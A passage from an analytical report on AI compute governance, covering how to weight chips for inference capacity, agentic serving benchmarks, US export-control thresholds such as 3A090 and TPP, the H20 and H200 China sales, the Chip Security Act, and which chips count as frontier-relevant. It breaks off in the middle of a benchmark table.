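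The interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, but not about whether the IPI weights them correctly. Errors in the weights could matter more. The B300 and GB300 accounted for about 47% of the mid-2026 index total. If they delivered half of their modelled throughput and every other chip delivered its full modelled throughput, total growth would be about 3.5-fold, well outside the interval. If all chips fell equally short, growth would still be 4.6-fold. The 3.5-fold figure assumes that the B300 and GB300 contributed almost nothing in mid-2025, when their sales had barely begun.

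Epoch AI expects growth to slow. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If quarterly sales kept growing at that rate, total capacity would eventually grow 3.3-fold a year too, and chips sold within the past year would make up 70% of it rather than 78%. The next hardware improvement also looks smaller. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200 has about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300, while the GB300 has eight times that of an H200.

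### What the benchmarks measure

Measured throughput reflects problems that a model of the hardware can miss, such as slow software, poor use of the cache and delays between chips. Three recent benchmarks measure it with recorded agent sessions. They test how well a system serves an agent, not whether the agent solves its task. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the same distinction.

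In August 2026, the firm released AgentX, which Quilici and colleagues describe. It replays 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and varies the number of simultaneous sessions to measure the trade-off between speed and total output. AA-AgentPerf, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, finds the largest number of coding agents a system can serve while meeting targets for response time and output speed. MLPerf Endpoints, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, uses both coding sessions and business workflows.

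| Benchmark | Length of the conversations |
|---|---|
| AgentX, with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Median of 88,000 input tokens, with one request in ten above 272,000 |
| AA-AgentPerf | 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000 |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 | Median of about 30,000 tokens at the first response, rising to about 200,000 by the 300th |

Only a measurement per chip can go straight into the coverage formula. Artificial Analysis leads with the number of agents per megawatt, which is useful to an operator with limited electricity. To turn that result into a weight, an analyst has to multiply it by the chip's power use:

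**agents per chip = agents per megawatt × megawatts per chip**

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia reports that a GB300 system served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s under one set of speed targets. Nvidia's commonly quoted power ratings are 700 watts for the H200 and 1,400 for the GB300. If their actual power use had the same ratio, each GB300 would serve up to 40 times as many agents as an H200, five times the advantage the IPI gives. This is the manufacturer's own best-case figure, so it would be a poor default weight. The conversion from agents per megawatt to agents per chip should also use measured power where possible, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* records the power that the processor and its memory draw during the test.

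The same methodology defines total throughput as input plus output tokens, including input read from cache. For the median AgentX request, with 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, input would make up 99.5% of the total. An analyst who compared one system's total throughput on such requests with another system's output tokens per second from a different benchmark would overstate the first system's performance by a factor of about 200.

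Results for the H200 on AgentX are much less one-sided. Quilici and colleagues found it competitive with the B200 per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 with certain software and few simultaneous users, but it fell behind at high loads because it ran out of memory. On Qwen3.5 397B, the B300 delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar when using 4-bit arithmetic. These comparisons involve different chips and measure performance per dollar, so they do not directly test the IPI's factor of eight, but they show how much the advantage of newer hardware depends on the workload.

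### How software changes the ranking

Software updates can change how chips compare even when the chips stay the same. Before 21 August 2026, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar in one AgentX comparison using DeepSeek V4 Pro. After that date, improvements to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, put the B200 ahead.

Kimi K3 had shown the opposite pattern. The model is too large for one B200 server, so operators had to place successive layers on different servers. At first, vLLM could not combine this arrangement with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Without it, the B200 performed badly and fell behind the MI355X, although AMD's software also had serious problems with long conversations.

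A chip's results can vary greatly even on the same day, depending on how the work is divided. In an AgentX test of MiniMax M3 on four-chip groups of GB200s, one way of dividing the work produced only 60% of the throughput of a simpler arrangement. In the slower arrangement, each chip kept a private part of the cache, so the system had to recalculate everything when a long session returned to a different chip. At a slightly lower load, the slower arrangement found 28.8% of its input in the cache, although 96% was theoretically reusable.

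Benchmarks differ in how far their software is tuned for the test. AgentX mostly uses publicly available configurations, so that its results resemble what ordinary customers get. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* criticises static benchmarks partly because companies often submit software built specifically for the test. Specially tuned results can still be useful for governance, because a well-funded developer could do the same tuning. But they show what a chip can do when experts run it, while results from public configurations are closer to what most owners can achieve now.

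### How latency targets change the ranking

An operator can usually serve more people by making each of them wait longer. Requiring a minimum speed for each user can therefore eliminate most of one chip's capacity while barely affecting another's.

MLPerf Endpoints provides a striking example. NVIDIA (2026) compared its GB300 and Vera Rubin systems on Kimi K3 at an average of at least 50 tokens per second for each user:

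| System | Chips | Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 48 | 48 | 2,210 | 46 |
| Vera Rubin | 32 | 1,024 | 41,414 | 1,294 |

Each Vera Rubin chip produced 28 times as many tokens as a chip from the earlier generation. Nvidia's published ratio is just over ten because it compares tokens per unit of electricity, and each Vera Rubin chip's share of the system's power was about 2.5 times as high. Epoch AI estimates only a 2.2-fold increase for the same change of generation.

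The speed requirement probably explains much of the gap. The GB300 system handled only one request per chip, compared with 32 for Vera Rubin, and might have produced far more in total if users had accepted slower answers. Software differences may also have contributed. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Vera Rubin one, so the 28-fold figure needs further checks before anyone uses it as a weight.

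Targets can concern the delay before the first token as well as the speed afterwards. Quilici and colleagues propose an experimental measure that combines them:

**effective speed = output tokens ÷ (time to first token + output tokens × time per output token)**

Suppose a system generates 413 tokens, AgentX's median output, at 50 per second. With a two-second wait for the first token, its effective speed is about 40 tokens per second. With a ten-second wait, it falls to 23. For an 8,600-token answer, the same ten-second wait would reduce the speed only to 47. The shorter the answer, the more the effective speed depends on fast prefill rather than fast decode.

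A governance authority can accept much longer delays than a commercial service would. An organisation running agents overnight may not care whether each answer takes ten seconds or a minute. If the coverage share is meant to estimate how much work such an organisation could do, a strict latency target would undervalue older, ungoverned chips and overstate coverage. The target is still needed when the share is meant for real-time uses.

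### How context length changes the ranking

Longer conversations increase the value of memory until the caches no longer fit. The B200 and B300 servers in the AgentX tests could keep about 22 million and 43 million tokens respectively. Suppose each has 200 agents whose conversations have no text in common:

| Average conversation | Total cache needed | B200 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|---|
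| 27,000 tokens | 5.4 million tokens | Fits | Fits |
| 150,000 tokens | 30 million tokens | Does not fit | Fits |
| 262,000 tokens | 52.4 million tokens | Does not fit | Does not fit |

At the average length used in AA-AgentPerf, the B300's extra memory gives it little advantage with this number of agents. At 150,000 tokens, it can keep results that the B200 would have to recalculate, or at least fetch from slower memory. At the IPI's length, both servers must use slower memory or serve fewer agents.

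AgentX recorded this effect. The B300 already had 91% of the input in its own memory when serving 384 agents, while the B200 had 73% when serving 196. A test that used only short conversations would have missed much of the difference.

### Choosing an inference weight

Bandwidth is the best weight when several parties must reproduce the calculation from public specifications. It is a reasonable default for a treaty annex, as long as chips without HBM have their own entry. The IPI is better for estimating how many long-running agents the world's chips could serve, because it includes memory capacity, arithmetic and links between chips. Memory capacity works best as a sensitivity test, especially for very large models or long conversations.

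Measured throughput cannot yet serve as the main global denominator. AgentX covered only Nvidia and AMD chips at launch, with Google's TPUs due later in 2026. Nvidia and AMD accounted for about 69% of the H100-equivalents in the January 2026 inventory. Using measured weights for their chips and modelled weights for the rest would bias the result, because measurements reflect software problems that models leave out.

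Measurements are best used to correct or test the modelled weights when results exist for every important chip type on the same model and with the same latency target. How much correction to apply depends on the period the share covers. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes a gap between measured performance and the hardware's theoretical limit as a sign that the software needs more work. The gap limits what owners can do today, but programmers may close it within months. A share describing present capacity should therefore use measured performance where available, while one for an agreement lasting several years should give more weight to the theoretical limit.

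## Where export rules draw the line between training and inference chips

US export law contains an official list of advanced AI chips, defined by published numerical tests. The tests mostly measure arithmetic speed, so the list leaves out some chips that are good at inference. Using the list as the denominator of a coverage share would still avoid most of the argument over which chips to count, and a government would find it hard to dismiss the result as arbitrary. But Congress also plans to use the list to decide which chips must carry a governance mechanism, so the share would come out close to 100%, however many chips the list leaves out.

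### From link speed to total processing performance

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the most important entry on the list, Export Control Classification Number 3A090. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. From October 2022, companies needed a licence to send 3A090 chips to China, and BIS's default was to refuse.

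The original 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 GB/s in both directions combined, according to the law firm Covington (2022), and it had to score at least 4,800 for arithmetic speed, as the threshold is usually quoted. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 GB/s. Chinese developers could therefore still buy chips suited to large training runs, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

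A second rule of the same name, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the link condition from November 2023. In its place came total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The formula for TPP is:

**TPP = trillions of dense operations per second × bits per operation**

The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its 8-bit speed gives the same TPP, because the speed doubles while the number of bits halves. The TPP definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) excludes speeds that assume sparsity.

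A chip's official TPP is the highest score across its number formats. The B300's commonly quoted dense speeds give it a TPP of about 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, so its official score is about 60,000, or 3.8 times the H100's. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use 8-bit speed, so a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. TPP and H100-equivalents are therefore not interchangeable as weights, even though both measure arithmetic performance.

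Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. It catches smaller chips that score below 4,800 individually but that a buyer could combine to match a larger one. The 2025 text has these thresholds:

| Part of 3A090 | What it covers | Does the H20 meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | No. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9. |
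| 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to under 5.92 | No. It misses the first TPP threshold by 32 points and the second density threshold by about 0.3. |
| 3A090.c | HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre | No. Its memory is already packaged with a processor. |

The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The density calculation assumes a die area of 814 square millimetres, the figure commonly quoted for the H100, whose die Nvidia also used for the H20. The large die helped keep the H20 off the list, because a chip with the same TPP and a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have met the second test in 3A090.b.

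3A090.a and 3A090.b also exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. Whether these rules cover a chip in that range can therefore depend on how its designer markets it.

### Memory controls that missed finished chips

None of the tests in 3A090.a or 3A090.b measures memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) first added memory to 3A090 in December 2024, with a bandwidth threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. That threshold is low by current standards. A stack of HBM3, a recent generation, typically moves 819 GB/s and has an area of about 110 square millimetres, or about 7 GB/s per square millimetre.

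But this control covers HBM sold separately and excludes packages that combine HBM with a chip whose main function is processing. A supplier needed a licence to send a stack of HBM to a Chinese chipmaker, while Nvidia could send an H20 containing six stacks' worth without one. The control made it harder for China to build its own inference chips but did not limit its purchases of finished ones.

### The H20

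On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia rather than by amending 3A090, so an analyst who consulted only the published list would have missed it.

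The US government soon eased the restriction. Nvidia said in July that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the H20, citing American proposals for location tracking. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

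The case for selling the H20 rested partly on its weakness in training, which Leicht points to. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology rather than have them turn to Huawei. A group of former officials and policy experts opposed the sales, writing to Lutnick in July 2025 that the H20 was well suited to inference and would speed up China's frontier AI work.

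Measurements by Yan and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues partly support both sides. The H20 fell far behind the H800 in training but came much closer when generating long answers, so the experts' claim about inference holds for long answers but not for work dominated by prefill.

The argument about Huawei depends on how quickly the company could have expanded. Nvidia sold roughly a million H20s in 2024. To replace that many on top of its own sales, Huawei would have needed to increase production sixfold based on the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025, or to a little over double based on Epoch AI's figure of 800,000. Huawei's chips also need HBM, which the December 2024 rule made harder to buy. A ban on the H20 would probably have reduced China's inference capacity, at least in the short term.

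Nvidia's H20 revenue was about $13.3 billion in the year to January 2025 and $4.6 billion in the following quarter, before the licence requirement took effect. Smaller sales later in 2025 added about $0.7 billion. At $12,200 each, the price used earlier for the first year, these sales add up to about 1.5 million chips:

| Measure | About 1.5 million H20s | Share of world total at the end of 2025 |
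|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 225,000 H100-equivalents | About 1% |
| Memory bandwidth | 6 million TB/s | About 9% |

Leaving the H20 out of the denominator hardly changes a training share, but it removes about a tenth of the world's memory bandwidth from the denominator of an inference share. That estimate assumes that Epoch AI's total of 70 million TB/s covers the same period.

Sales of weaker chips to China have continued. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. If those chips were all H20s sold at the same price, that revenue would represent about 200,000 more chips.

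### The January 2026 ceilings on arithmetic and memory

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. BIS now considers applications to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if the chip meets both of these limits:

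- a TPP below 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, counting HBM and any other memory of the same basic type

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the MI325X at 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s, much closer to both limits.

The new ceilings determine which listed chips can get more lenient treatment. Listed chips above either ceiling still face a presumption of denial. The ceilings do not add any chip to 3A090, so a chip with very high bandwidth and a TPP of 1,500 would still be off the list.

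Exporters must also have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. A company may export to China at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers. BIS measures that limit in TPP, but measuring it in bandwidth would give the same result because the limit compares shipments of the same product.

A tariff introduced in the same month uses bandwidth as well as TPP, so it can treat chips with the same TPP differently. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, one of the tariff's two categories covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The H200 falls within this category, but the H100, which has the same TPP, does not because its bandwidth is only 3,350 GB/s.

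The other category starts just above a TPP of 20,800. Introl's figure for the MI325X uses a rounded speed of 1,300 TFLOP/s, which would put the chip narrowly outside the tariff. AMD's more precise speed of about 1,307 TFLOP/s gives a TPP of 20,912, which puts it inside. Classifying chips near a threshold therefore requires unrounded specifications.

The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records reported in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The figure does not measure how many chips reached China. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there.

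If all the approved chips had been H200s and Nvidia had delivered them, they would have provided about four times the arithmetic speed of the 1.5 million H20s but less memory bandwidth, about 4.2 million TB/s compared with 6 million. Of these two groups, a legal denominator would count only the H200s.

### What is in force in December 2026

The latest major change took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The firm's summary lists no new TPP or density thresholds, but an analyst should check the current text of 3A090 before publishing a figure.

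The main requirements are now:

- **Destination.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to three groups of countries that face US restrictions, including China. The November rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies operating there.
- **Ownership.** Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that companies with headquarters in China need a licence wherever they are located.
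- **Remote access.** Exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the 12 million can be spread over several linked data centres. The remote-access rule can also apply to already installed chips if the operator starts using them for such customers.

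Because the remote-access threshold is based on arithmetic performance, the amount of inference it permits depends on the chip. About 758 H200s reach the threshold, as do 200 GB300s with a TPP of 60,000 each. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index rates one GB300 as equivalent to eight H200s, so the 200 GB300s could serve about twice as many agents as the 758 H200s, even though they would have less than half the total memory bandwidth. H20s do not count towards the threshold because the rule covers only listed chips.

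### Which chips the Chip Security Act would reach

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A House committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* from the legislative tracker The Lobby. When congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the defence bill, people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that its text had changed little. As of 4 December, neither chamber had passed the final package.

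Of the text's several versions, the one the House Rules Committee (2025) published would require a covered chip to have a location-verification mechanism before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The version Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) proposed in June 2026 begins with an official assessment of which mechanisms can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

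The July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives defines covered products as chips in entry 3A090 of the export control list or the related entry 3A001.z, and computers that contain them. If the final law keeps that definition, an exported H100 would need a mechanism and an H20 would not, because BIS restricted the H20 without adding it to the list. The two-million-chip example, in which only the H100s are governed, would then describe the law's effect on exports quite well.

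The definition also covers separately sold HBM (3A090.c), even though it has no processor and cannot reply to a server checking its location. BIS avoided a similar problem in the November 2026 rule by excluding 3A090.c.

A definition tied to 3A090 would also let BIS change what the law covers by changing a threshold, without another vote in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten licensing and is part of the same defence package, relies on the list too. But according to The Lobby's *S. 4456*, it would also cover "functionally equivalent products" for data centres.

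### Why a legal denominator is circular

Suppose a law requires a mechanism on every chip on a list, and everyone complies. If the denominator includes only listed chips, the coverage share is 100% whether the analyst weights chips by arithmetic, bandwidth or anything else, because every chip counted is governed.

The result stays at 100% even if the government shortens the list. Suppose the world has a million each of the H20, H100 and B200, and the law requires a mechanism on every chip above a TPP threshold. The commonly quoted specifications for the B200 are a TPP of about 40,000, 8 TB/s of bandwidth, and 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed.

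| Chips that need a mechanism | Coverage of listed chips | Coverage of all arithmetic speed | Coverage of all memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more (H100 and B200) | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| TPP of 21,000 or more (B200 only) | 100% | 69% | 52% |

Raising the threshold removes the mechanism from a million H100s but doesn't change the coverage of listed chips. A government could even increase that coverage by delisting chips that lack the mechanism.

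The legal denominator can also be defined in two ways under the Chip Security Act. An H100 in Texas is a 3A090 chip, but the Act would require a mechanism only if someone exported it. If the denominator includes every 3A090 chip in the world, coverage could not rise much above the 28% of AI computing power outside the United States. If it includes only the exports that the Act covers, full compliance would give 100% coverage.

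Measuring coverage only among the chips that a law reaches is still useful because it gives an enforcement agency the compliance rate it needs. A rate of 80% would mean that a fifth of the capacity that should carry a mechanism lacks one. To measure how much of the world's capacity the law governs, an analyst should count every chip in the denominator, including those that no export rule mentions, and use the legal list only to estimate the numerator.

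## Which chips count as frontier-relevant under each denominator

The export list leaves out chips such as the H20, so an analyst counting the world's capacity needs a technical test instead. A frontier-relevant chip is one that contributes materially to building or running the most capable models. Nobody has agreed on how large a contribution counts as material, so anyone who publishes a coverage share has to choose a cut-off and state it.

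### Deriving a cut-off from a job

One way to choose is to start from a job and work out the weakest chip that could do it. For training, take a run of 10²⁶ operations in six months on at most 100,000 chips, at 30% utilisation:

**minimum speed = operations ÷ (chips × seconds × utilisation)**

Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so each chip needs a peak of about 211 TFLOP/s. This threshold applies to 16-bit speed, because nearly all AI chips can train in a 16-bit floating-point format. A cluster of 100,000 chips is large but realistic. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 site already has 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s.

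The inference threshold is based on running the open model Kimi K3 on at most 32 linked chips, at 20 tokens per second for each user. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights occupy 1.4 TB, so each of 32 chips must hold about 44 GB. With many users in a batch, nearly every expert is in use at each step, so the chips read almost all of the weights 20 times a second. That takes 28 TB/s in total, or 0.88 TB/s per chip. These minimums favor weak chips because they leave out the memory and bandwidth needed for the KV cache.

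Halving the minimum chip speed corresponds to a training cluster of 200,000 chips, and doubling it corresponds to one of 50,000. For inference, halving the cut-off corresponds to a group of 64 chips, and doubling it to a group of 16.

### The chip table

"Int" marks an integer-only speed. The ratio column gives the bytes a chip can move for every 1,000 8-bit operations it can perform. The Inference Performance Index (IPI) column uses the ratios in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, with the H200 set to 1.

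| Chip | 16-bit TFLOP/s | 8-bit TFLOP/s | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ratio | IPI | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 624 int | 80 | 2.0 | 3.3 | – | In | In |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.7 | – | In | In |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1 | In | In |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 13.5 | – | Out | In |
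| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 186 | 8 | 1.6 | – | In | In |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 | 8 | 1.6 | 8 | In | In |
| Nvidia VR200 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 | 22 | 1.3 | about 18 | In | In |
| AMD MI355X | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 | 8 | 1.6 | – | In | In |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 394 int | 16 | 0.8 | 2.1 | – | Out | Out |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 int | 32 | 1.6 | 0.9 | – | In | Out |
| Google TPU7x | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 | 1.6 | – | In | In |
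| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 96 | 2.9 | 2.2 | – | In | In |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 | 1.9 | – | In | In |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | 640 int | 64 | 1.6 | 2.5 | – | In | In |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 1,560 int | 128 | 3.2 | 2.1 | – | In | In |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 500 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.6 | – | In | In |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 500 | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 4.0 | – | In | In |
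| OpenAI Jalapeño | – | 3,400 | 216 | 15.4 | 4.5 | – | Unproven | In |
| Groq LPU (first generation) | 188 | 750 int | 0.23 | 80 | 107 | – | Out | Separate |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000 | – | 44 | 21,000 | – | – | Separate | Separate |

The memory figures for the H200 and GB200 are from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, those for Jalapeño are from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and those for Groq are from Caballo Compute's *InferBench*. The Cerebras row is from youngju.dev (2026). Most of the other figures are rounded versions of commonly quoted manufacturer specifications, which an analyst should confirm before publishing a share. The Ascend 950 rows use the specifications Huawei announced in 2025, with 16-bit speed taken as half the 8-bit speed. The finished products may differ.

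The H100, GB200, GB300, MI355X and TPU7x all have ratios of bandwidth to arithmetic speed of 1.6 or 1.7, so comparing any two of them on either measure gives almost the same result. The training and bandwidth denominators give different results mostly for a few chips with unusual ratios, above all the H20, Ascend 950DT and Jalapeño, which have high ratios, and the TPU v6e, which has a low one.

A chip's weight also depends on its exact version. SemiAnalysis lists the B300 at 13,500 TFLOP/s for dense 4-bit work, 10% below the figure usually quoted for the GB300, and gives its usable memory as 268 GB. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* lists AMD's MI455X and MI450X with the same 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth, but with 432 GB and 288 GB of memory respectively. The two count equally when weighted by bandwidth, but an MI455X counts as 1.5 MI450Xs when weighted by memory capacity.

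### Which chips change status

| Cut-off | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Halved (200,000 chips for training, 64 for inference) | H20 and TPU v5e enter | TPU v6e enters |
| Doubled (50,000 chips for training, 16 for inference) | A100 and Ascend 910B leave | A100, H100, Ascend 910B and Ascend 950PR leave |

The changes on the training side hardly affect the total. All the H20s sold amount to about 1% of the world's arithmetic speed. The A100's contribution is probably smaller still. Epoch AI's spending and price data imply that Nvidia sold about 200,000 A100s in 2023, which in 16-bit training do the work of about 32,000 H100s running at 8 bits. (Nvidia sold many more in earlier years, partly before Epoch AI's data begin.)

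On the inference side, doubling the cut-off removes the H100, because 16 of them have only 1.28 TB of memory and Kimi K3 needs 1.4. Subtracting roughly 2 million H200s from Epoch AI's 4.3 million Hopper chips outside China leaves about 2.3 million H100s, with about 11% of the world's 70 million TB/s. If the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s in use at the end of 2025 carried a mechanism and nothing else did, dropping the H100s would raise coverage by bandwidth from 39% to 44%. (This assumes that the bandwidth total has the same date.)

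The inference cut-off also depends on the model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro needs about 800 GB at 4 bits, or 25 GB on each of 32 chips, so the TPU v6e would qualify with the same group size. Small changes in assumptions can also affect which chips meet the training cut-off. The TPU v5e misses it by 14 TFLOP/s and would pass if utilisation were 33% instead of 30%.

Given this sensitivity, it is safer to keep borderline chips in the denominator, where a slow chip already gets a low weight, and to publish the result with and without them. Excluding a chip should require evidence of a physical limit, such as too little memory or no fast links, which will last as long as the chip does. Programmers can remove a software limit in months, and an owner can remove a deployment limit by connecting the same chips differently. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues, about accelerators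 in general, that two configurations of the same hardware can have entirely different capabilities.

### A100 and Hopper chips

A100s can still handle large training runs. A six-month run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 68,000 of them, compared with 21,000 H100s. At the usual power ratings of 400 and 700 watts, the A100s would draw about 27 megawatts and the H100s about 15, before cooling and other equipment. Training on A100s would be expensive, but a state or a large company could afford it. The A100's hardware lacks fast 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which reduces the chip's weight in the count but does not rule out training. A100s therefore stay in the count until their owners scrap them.

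Hopper chips count fully toward training compute but much less toward long-context inference. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's agentic capacity in mid-2026, as measured by the index, and Google's TPU v7 provided another 14%. All Hopper, AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips and the older TPUs together provided the remaining 13%. When measured by arithmetic speed, the 4.3 million Hopper chips sold outside China alone account for about 13%.

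Vendor benchmarks suggest an even steeper decline. NVIDIA reports that, on recorded coding sessions, a GB300 system delivered up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200s with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. Since a GB300 has twice the power rating of an H200, those ratios imply up to about 30 and 160 times the throughput per chip, compared with eight times in the index.

The larger gap with Kimi K3 has a physical cause, but a vendor's best case does not justify giving an H200 a weight of 1/160. Nvidia's fastest links join only eight H200s, and the model does not fit on eight, so the chips must exchange data over a slower network at every step. This makes a demanding speed target hard to meet. Measurements of H200s running Kimi K3 overnight, with no latency target, would show how much to raise the weight.

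SemiAnalysis names nine kinds of hardware in its AgentX test system, including the H200 but not the A100, so the best available weight for the A100 is a modelled one. That weight is probably too high, because programmers now write most new inference software for later generations of chips.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Treating Ascend as one product would hide large differences between its chips. The 910C packages two 910B-type processors, so it has about twice the speed and memory of a 910B. Running at 16 bits, a 910B is equivalent to 0.16 of an H100 training at 8 bits, and a 910C to 0.39.

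In September 2025 Huawei announced two versions of its next-generation Ascend chip. It planned to release the 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, in early 2026 and the 950DT, for decode and training, at the end of 2026. Both have the same processor, but the 950PR has cheaper, slower memory. Weighted by arithmetic performance, either version counts as about half an H100. Weighted by memory bandwidth, the 950PR counts as 0.48 H100s and the 950DT as 1.19. A sales estimate that doesn't separate the two versions is therefore enough for a training denominator but could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in an inference denominator.

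The 950PR also belongs in the training count, whatever Huawei intends it for, because it has the same arithmetic throughput as the 950DT. Its slow memory would lengthen the memory-bound parts of a training step, so measurements of training speed might justify giving it a lower weight.

Ascend clusters are no longer too small for training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If the comparison used the chip numbers that Hardwareluxx gives, Colossus 2 has about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and Horinger has about 96,000, more than four times what the 10²⁶ run requires.

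Software and reliability are more serious problems. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia for training. But Huawei has reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The Pangu run shows that large-scale training is possible, at least for the engineers who know the hardware best, so Ascend chips should stay in the training denominator. If outside developers trained competitive models on them, there would be much less reason to discount their peak speed.

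### Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips belong in both denominators. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them. Anthropic also runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips.

The evidence for training is strongest for the TPU7x, also called Ironwood. Google used 8,192 of them for a pretraining test in the latest round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, and reports 96% scaling efficiency up to 4,096 chips. It also ran an agentic reinforcement-learning test on 640 chips, generating attempts and updating the model at the same time. The training chips spent less than 3% of the run waiting, compared with 75% for the servers the Olmo 3 team used to update its model.

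The same benchmark gives the largest run that anyone submitted for each chip, as Hardwareluxx reports:

| Chip | Largest MLPerf run (chips) |
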